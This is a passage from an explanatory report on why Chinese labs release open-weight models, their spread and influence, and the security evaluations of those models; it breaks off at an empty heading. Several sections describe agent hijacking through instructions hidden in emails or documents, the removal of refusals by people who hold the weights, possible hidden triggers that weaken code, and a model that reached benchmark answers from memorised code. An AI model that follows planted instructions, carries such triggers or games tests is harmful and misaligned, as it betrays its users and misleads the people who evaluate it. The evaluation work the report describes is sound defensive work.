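# China's open-weight AI strategy and the debate over its safety

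## Why do Chinese AI labs publish the weights of their best models?

Since 2024, many Chinese AI companies have released their strongest language models as open weights, which anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, is the most famous. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, and the startups Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) make Kimi and GLM, respectively. The leading American labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. American politicians and researchers disagree about whether the Chinese releases serve a Chinese government plan and how much harm they could do. Chinese officials have also begun to weigh the risks.

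### What a lab gives away

A language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and they hold most of what it has learned, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines or train it further to change how it behaves.

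The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface (API), so it can monitor traffic, ban accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once a copy of an open-weight model is on someone else's hardware. The developer can delete the file from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but that does not remove copies people have already downloaded, and a corrected version helps only users who switch to it. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that after people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

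Publishing weights is less than open source, which many developers take to include the training data and training code. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese labs, that hardly anyone releases all of this. Outsiders can run and alter Qwen or Kimi, but they cannot fully trace what went into them. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and fills 1.56 terabytes, so it needs serious hardware. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights and is small enough for a decent laptop, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

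### From Qwen 2.5 to GLM-5.4

In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on the most powerful AI chips, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese labs were behind in both chips and language models, and many of them started from Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, launched in September 2024, was an early sign that this would change. It included more than 100 open-weight models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), though Alibaba's licence limited some of them to research.

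On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under a licence that allows almost any use. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. R1's success encouraged other Chinese firms to publish their weights. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2 in July, as did Z.ai with GLM-4.5.

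By the summer of 2026, Chinese labs usually sold access to their main releases first and published the weights a little later.

| Model | Developer | First access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | April | April |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | by September |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October | early November |
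| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 23 November | still unpublished when Z.ai launched it |

Waiting a week or two to publish the weights gives a lab a short monopoly on its own model, which is probably worth something. But Z.ai said it delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It promised similar work before releasing GLM-5.4, but gave no date. Moonshot released the weights of its most recent flagship on schedule, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

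### What the labs get out of it

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), written for the Takshashila Institution in India, quotes the remark in its survey of explanations. Founders are likely to describe their own motives favourably, so the behaviour of DeepSeek's rivals is better evidence. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Zixuan Li, who directs its product strategy, said DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become "really famous" by publishing its model and still earn money from its API.

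Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was blunter in March 2024, when Kimi was still closed. Yang said it would very likely be irrational for the owner of a leading model to publish it, though laggards might do so to stir things up. Moonshot published K2 sixteen months later. The remark fits Moonshot itself rather well, since a lab that trails the frontier gives up fewer sales by publishing and gains more from the attention. Attention also helps a startup find investors and staff, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks other labs learned from DeepSeek's fame. The claim about staff is plausible, but it rests on what people in the field say rather than on any count of hires.

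Li gave another reason, which applies to Chinese firms in particular. Without open weights, Z.ai would not get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API." A bank in Ohio, for example, may refuse to send customer records to a server run by a Chinese company, but with the weights it can run the same model in its own data centre and keep the records there. This is only one executive's account, but Li was admitting that foreigners distrust the company, which a product director would not say for effect. That distrust also helps explain why publishing can make sense for Z.ai when it would not for OpenAI, whose API foreign customers already accept.

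#### Too few chips

The most debated motive is China's shortage of computing power, or compute. Cheung and Wang report that Liang told investors in May 2026 that China has only five per cent of the compute of the United States, which puts it two years behind. The figure comes from a leaked transcript, and The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of the meeting, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. In Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) wrote of comments "widely attributed" to Liang. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* draws on minutes of the meeting, so it adds little independent support for the exact figure. The spending gap is also large, though smaller in proportion. The four largest US technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025,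 against under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

A national chip shortage can lead a firm to publish weights because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. A firm that answers all users' requests itself needs more chips with every new customer. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. A week later it published the weights. Seven providers were soon using their own chips to offer K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

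Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. If scarcity drove the releases, they argue, labs with few chips would publish and labs with many would charge. Yet Alibaba has the largest cloud in China and publishes the most models, and Meta published Llama while facing no export controls. They add that Chinese cloud providers have had idle capacity for serving models. The argument shows that a firm can have good reasons to publish without being short of chips, but it does not rule out that Moonshot had none to spare for new subscribers in July 2026. The Alibaba example is also weaker than it looks, because the company kept some of its top models closed in 2025 and 2026, as the scarcity theory would predict of a firm with a big cloud. Chan argues that the shortage makes open weights more attractive but does not fully account for them.

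Jin and colleagues looked for the effect on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies developers make of a project to work on it, around major US policy events. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, and the gap was widest around export controls on chips. The timing fits the idea that American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. But forks measure what developers do with code that is already public, and different people decide whether to publish a flagship model.

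Publishing may also save compute in training, but this is less clear. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese lab 01.AI, compares the Chinese labs to a study group in which each builds on the others' releases, so fewer of them have to solve a problem that another lab has already solved. Yang said in August 2025 that opening Kimi does not improve the base model. According to Yang, it brings customers, such as a startup that trains a legal assistant on top of K2. Both can be right, because a lab can learn a lot from its rivals' weights even if it learns very little from publishing its own.

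#### Chipmakers and prices

Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its chips. When weights are published, engineers at Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can all tune their hardware and software to the same model. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that Chinese products are rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. This clearly benefits Beijing. The benefit to DeepSeek is less direct, since it could give Huawei its weights privately, but publishing them also reaches the rest of the industry, including every customer who might buy Chinese chips to run DeepSeek's models.

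The releases also put pressure on American labs' prices. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, reported the launch of Kimi K3 under a headline that called it "just as good and half the price." Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a free model good enough for most business uses limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less revenue to spend on the next model. The discount varies. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It is easy to believe that the releases put pressure on prices, but harder to believe that labs publish for this reason, because the lab that publishes bears the cost while all its rivals share the benefit. Yang's remark about laggards stirring things up is the closest any founder comes to acknowledging this motive.

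### Earning money from a free model

Most customers do not want to run a model of a terabyte or more themselves, so they pay someone else to run it, and the lab that made it is an obvious choice. Chan's explanation is that Moonshot therefore keeps selling subscriptions and API access after other companies start hosting Kimi. Most of the first outside providers of K3 charged the same price as Moonshot, at least initially.

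Alibaba also rents out computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for computing. Its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, though outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue came from Qwen. Li told AI Proem that Z.ai has no cloud business, so it has to make the model itself the product. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. In the leaked transcript, Liang says he hopes for a few hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026 and calls API sales a fallback that could support a listed company. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, citing the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open and that this does not prevent it from making money.

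The licence terms have been tightening. The licence for Kimi K2 asked very large commercial users only to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba sought a similar share of hosts' revenue with Qwen 3.8. Small users still pay nothing, but large hosts now face something close to a royalty. In late 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues thought it was unclear how lucrative releasing open weights would be, and the new licences suggest that the labs had doubts too.

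### A state plan or the firms' own choice?

The Chinese government has favoured open source since before large language models existed, and used the phrase "open source and openness" in its 2017 plan for AI. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of cloud computing for training. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster notes that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and reads it as showing an unresolved tension rather than unconditional support for open source.

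The US House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November with the House Homeland Security Committee, describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and says that the stage of charging for it has begun. The chairmen cite the State Council's call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." They also say that state funds and subsidised compute help leading developers sustain heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the staff of a US congressional commission, had likewise concluded in March that China had gone "all in" on open AI.

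Meinhardt and colleagues, by contrast, found that state support played a substantial role but was "not the sole determinant." They found that the state mostly created favorable conditions through trained engineers, public research money and computing infrastructure, and gave little direct subsidy to open models. Their strongest example is DeepSeek, which seems to have succeeded with little, if any, direct state support. The premier invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had drawn wide attention.

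Some of this disagreement arises because the accounts fit different periods. Stanford's account fits DeepSeek when it released R1, and the committees' account fits 2026 better. In the leaked transcript, Liang complains that "the government won't give me a single cent." Yet in the same month the Big Fund, a state-backed chip fund, was due to join DeepSeek's first outside financing, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). State support also varies by company, as state entities had backed Z.ai earlier. DeepSeek's goals also differ from the state's. It puts artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, ahead of profit, whereas Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for it.

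Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, which is hard to reconcile with a government order to publish. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Beijing has not forced it to release them. Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max in 2025. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The managers seem to have won for a while, since the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 was available only through the API and Qwen 3.7 Max stayed closed in May.

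Then in July Alibaba reversed itself and opened the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Willison cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who suggested that Xi's speech may have influenced the decision. But Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 and promised to open its weights the day before Xi spoke, and Alibaba followed Moonshot's example in asking companies that host its model for a share of their revenue. Because the speech and Moonshot's announcement came only a day apart, the timing doesn't show how much political encouragement or competition from a strong rival influenced Alibaba.

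As Webster says, Beijing could certainly stop these releases, so it at least tolerates them. Evidence also points to state encouragement and, by 2026, state funding, but it does not show the state directing which models a firm must publish. The difference between encouraging and directing releases may matter less to foreign governments than it seems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption of the models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." The difference matters more for predicting what the labs will do next, because firms that publish for commercial reasons can also stop for them, as Alibaba did for a few months, without any change of policy in Beijing.

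## Does worldwide use of these models give China influence over their users?

CNAS claims that adoption by itself gives Beijing leverage. This assumes that many people use the models, and that using them exposes people to something Chinese firms or officials can control. The models are certainly widely used, although the usual statistics are easy to misread. Control is harder to show, and it depends a lot on whether users run downloaded weights or send requests to a server in China.

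### How widely the models are used

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the most quoted comparison, found that Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models 15.8 per cent. The study counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Most of the other two-thirds of downloads were of models from individuals and online communities, many of whom upload adapted or compressed copies of other people's models, so a Qwen model that a hobbyist has compressed may not count as Chinese. The sample also includes image generators and other models that have little to do with chatbots.

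*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) got a much more lopsided result by counting only about 1,500 prominent language models. By March 2026 the Chinese ones had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and the American ones 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million. But about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, and automated testing especially inflates the numbers for small models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it counts only once. Compared only with models of similar size, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did exceptionally well and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than its peers. Alibaba's lead therefore comes largely from small models and is a poor guide to which large model a bank or an airline would pick.

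OpenRouter measures use more directly by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. US companies sent more than 30 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February 2026 until CNBC reported the figures in July, according to Quartz (2026). The share had been 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. Across all customers, six of the nine busiest models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

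These numbers leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because the platform attracts traffic for models that have no API elsewhere. The numbers also measure tokens rather than spending, and an OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that the Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the top American ones. If half of a group's tokens go to models that cost 75 per cent less, those models get only a fifth of the spending.

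Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles to find which language models researchers report using. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, since papers that compare many routinely include Qwen. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of these single-family papers used an open-weight model, and 61 per cent of those used a Chinese one, mostly Qwen. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. The latter figure was 0.3 per cent in 2023, so use abroad has grown quickly, but scientists in China account for much of the total. The comparison is limited because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

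None of these measures shows what a company does with a model. The House committees asked three companies about this, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their answers. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an outside developer recognised it. Many people probably use Chinese models without knowing it.

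### Rules that come with the technology

Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, has been unusually frank about how free models could serve Chinese diplomacy. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang translate in part, Zhang describes open weights as a "digital public good" and says that countries that adopt it will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it." Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules on their own.

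A month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China launched a body that could put this into practice, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It has 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia, and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up about a decade earlier. In both cases China built an institution around something developing countries need, loans from the bank and mainly access to models from the new organisation, before Washington had proposed an alternative.

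The models may give China less influence than loans do. A lender can withhold the next loan from a government that votes against its wishes, but any government can download Qwen without joining anything, and China cannot take back the copy. Training may give China more influence than the models do. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that China plans some 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which would bring officials and engineers into lasting contact with Chinese institutions.

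Chatham House makes the more modest claim that China's bid to write the rules would win little support without impressive models, and that any limit on foreign downloads, which Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed, would reduce the models' appeal. This seems right about prestige, but Zhang's stronger claim, that norms follow the technology, still needs an example of a government that changed its AI rules because its engineers use Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, but this does not show that Singapore has adopted Chinese rules. In the United States, wide use has so far led to a congressional report urging restrictions. China seems more likely to gain influence through technical standards than through political norms, because developers have already published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen and have some reason to keep their software compatible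 with it. The new organisation is less than five months old, so it is early to judge.

### Could China cut its users off?

American critics worry more about dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen think AI could be worse, since anyone can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, where it is harder to find than network equipment.

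DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest that removing Chinese models would be a minor inconvenience for most uses but difficult for a few. The food-delivery company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a way it called "non-trivial", meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

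Open weights also differ from Huawei's equipment because a phone network depends on its supplier for repairs and software updates, while the weights on Airbnb's rented servers will run just as well next year whatever happens to Alibaba. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Beijing had no service to cancel. Chinese scholars make the same point in defending open weights at home. Zhang and Xu warn that the owner of a foreign closed model could cut off service at any time, and Cheung and Wang explain that weights let China's government, banks and military run models entirely offline. By the same reasoning, holding the weights should protect Airbnb from Alibaba.

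But that protection covers only the version Airbnb already has. Models become outdated within months, and a company that wants the next one must accept whatever terms come with it. The Kimi K3 licence already requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot or Beijing could also decide to keep the next model in China, and users who want open weights would then have to use a weaker one. In the latest ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

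Worldwide use of these models gives Chinese firms some bargaining power, but probably not much. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Lindy could presumably switch again for a lower price. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost." He may well be right, but companies that care only about cost are also unlikely to stay with a Chinese model if a cheaper one appears.

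### Where the data goes

The House China Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) warned that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China. Companies therefore have good reason to keep customer records out of the app and any API that runs on Chinese servers. They can avoid this problem by running the weights elsewhere, as Airbnb does with a US-based provider. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology and data policy, argues that the risk depends on who operates the server. By that test, customer records are safer with Kimi on an American host's machines than with an American open-weight model on a server in Shanghai.

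Sacks's test works well for a chatbot that only returns text to its user. It is less reassuring for an agent, a model that can send emails or run programs, because an agent on an American server can still send data elsewhere if its training or an email it receives leads it to.

### Political slant and planted instructions

A model keeps what it learned in training when it is moved to another server. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates are less striking than that ratio. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are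 Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

Language made a bigger difference when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later with a larger set of questions. On average the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This is consistent with labs censoring their models mainly to satisfy regulators at home. It also means that Chinese speakers, including those outside China, are the most exposed, rather than the Latin American and Arab users whom Beijing is courting. CAISI's more recent assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test political content, so newer models may behave differently. Users who have the weights can retrain a model to correct slanted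 answers. Many users will never notice the slant, because they use the models for tasks such as Airbnb's customer support, where questions about subjects like Taiwan are rare.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent reading it follows them instead of its user's. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

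Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the model a simulated workspace and hid attacks in its emails, calendar events and documents. They chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using the most effective one for each of four malicious tasks and each hiding place. None worked on GLM-5.2. The testers then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model, this time with one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison with the closed models is slightly unfair to GLM-5.2, because they ran with their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone who downloaded it. A hijacked agent follows planted instructions no matter who wrote them, so hijacking is a serious security problem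 for the user but helps a criminal gang as much as it helps Beijing.

Chinese critics reply that Washington's warnings are meant to protect its market position. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave their argument some support by presenting the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The government has a commercial interest in the subject. But CAISI has since reported that Kimi is relatively uncensored in English and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and it would have had little reason to publish those findings if its only aim were to scare customers away.

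A model might behave normally until something triggers it to act differently, and this is the hardest risk to test for. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. This may be unintended, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could also affect how it writes code. But a developer could also train in a trigger deliberately, and outsiders would struggle to find it without the training data. CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 do not report a deliberate trigger, but the tests were mostly designed to measure other things. Retraining is less effective against triggers than against censorship, because a company can check whether it has corrected an answer about Taiwan but cannot check for a trigger it does not know about.

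## How much do the releases add to the danger of misuse?

A hidden trigger would mostly harm the company that uses the model, while misuse harms other people, such as the customers of a bank that a criminal hacks with a downloaded model's help. Criminals hacked banks long before language models existed, so the useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Nearly all the evidence concerns hacking, which the models have recently become very good at.

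### Which safeguards survive a release

The refusals that a model learns in training are the only developer safeguards contained in its weights. Monitoring, account bans and filters on questions and answers work only on the developer's own servers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often easily undo the refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but an attacker can choose a different host or run the model privately.

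Refusals are inconsistent even when nobody has tampered with the weights. When CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, it refused most of them. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that uses a security flaw, when no bad purpose was stated. Security staff write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. Anthropic deals with this by offering Mythos, its most capable hacking model, only to organisations it has vetted, but Z.ai cannot vet people who already have the weights.

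### How far behind the open models are

UK AISI gave several models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed an expert with ten years' experience. The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own in simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

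UK AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from the short tasks and the seven-month figure from the networks. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it tested fewer networks than short tasks and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance depended heavily on the test. It matched a leading closed model released five months earlier on the short tasks, but on one of the networks, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

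Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further in that network. Shortly before Moonshot published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI ran the model ten times for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts. The network has no human defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to a large bank.

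The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

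Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own measurements, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well short of the 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

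Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws deserves more caution, because the test, CyberGym, uses known flaws, which a model may partly remember from training. In a different bug-finding test, the security firm Irregular found that remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so their scores may be inflated too. Remembered code is less of a worry in Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, which required a model to plan and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

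Anthropic published its own tests in September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model of the same name built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, did so in 56 (14 per cent). The difference is too small to show that either model is better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers or governments come to fear open weights. But a company gains little by telling customers that a cheaper rival nearly matches its own model, and CAISI, which does not sell models, had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

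Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index of hacking ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

| Test | Open-weight model | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
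| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Anthropic, working exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

Four to seven months is therefore a fair summary of the lag, but it is too early to say that the lag is still shrinking. UK AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have reproduced much of it within weeks, at least in building exploits. Closed models have also improved. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten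 the hardest simulated network UK AISI has built. If the lag holds, a model that can do the same will be available to download by about the middle of 2027.

### What defenders can do with the time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the aim was to fix flaws before a similar model became widely available. The defenders' head start looked large at that point. Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and Anthropic reported that the only other model to achieve it did so on two, with the help of proprietary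 software.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. Counting to 28 August, Glasswing's members had about 20 weeks before the weights were released. They used the programme to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's report on its September tests, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

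Finding so many flaws helps only once somebody has written corrections and users have installed them. A hospital that updates its systems every June and December would still have been exposed in September to a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in July. Publishing a correction can even help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw. Chmura expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws, and 20 weeks is short for organisations that update slowly.

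Sceptics doubt that the head start was as large as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. CAISI's figures only partly support this. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on security puzzles (71 per cent against 66) but lower on ExploitBench (41 per cent against 57). OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, so defenders outside Glasswing had a strong model, though one less able to build exploits.

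### What attackers gain

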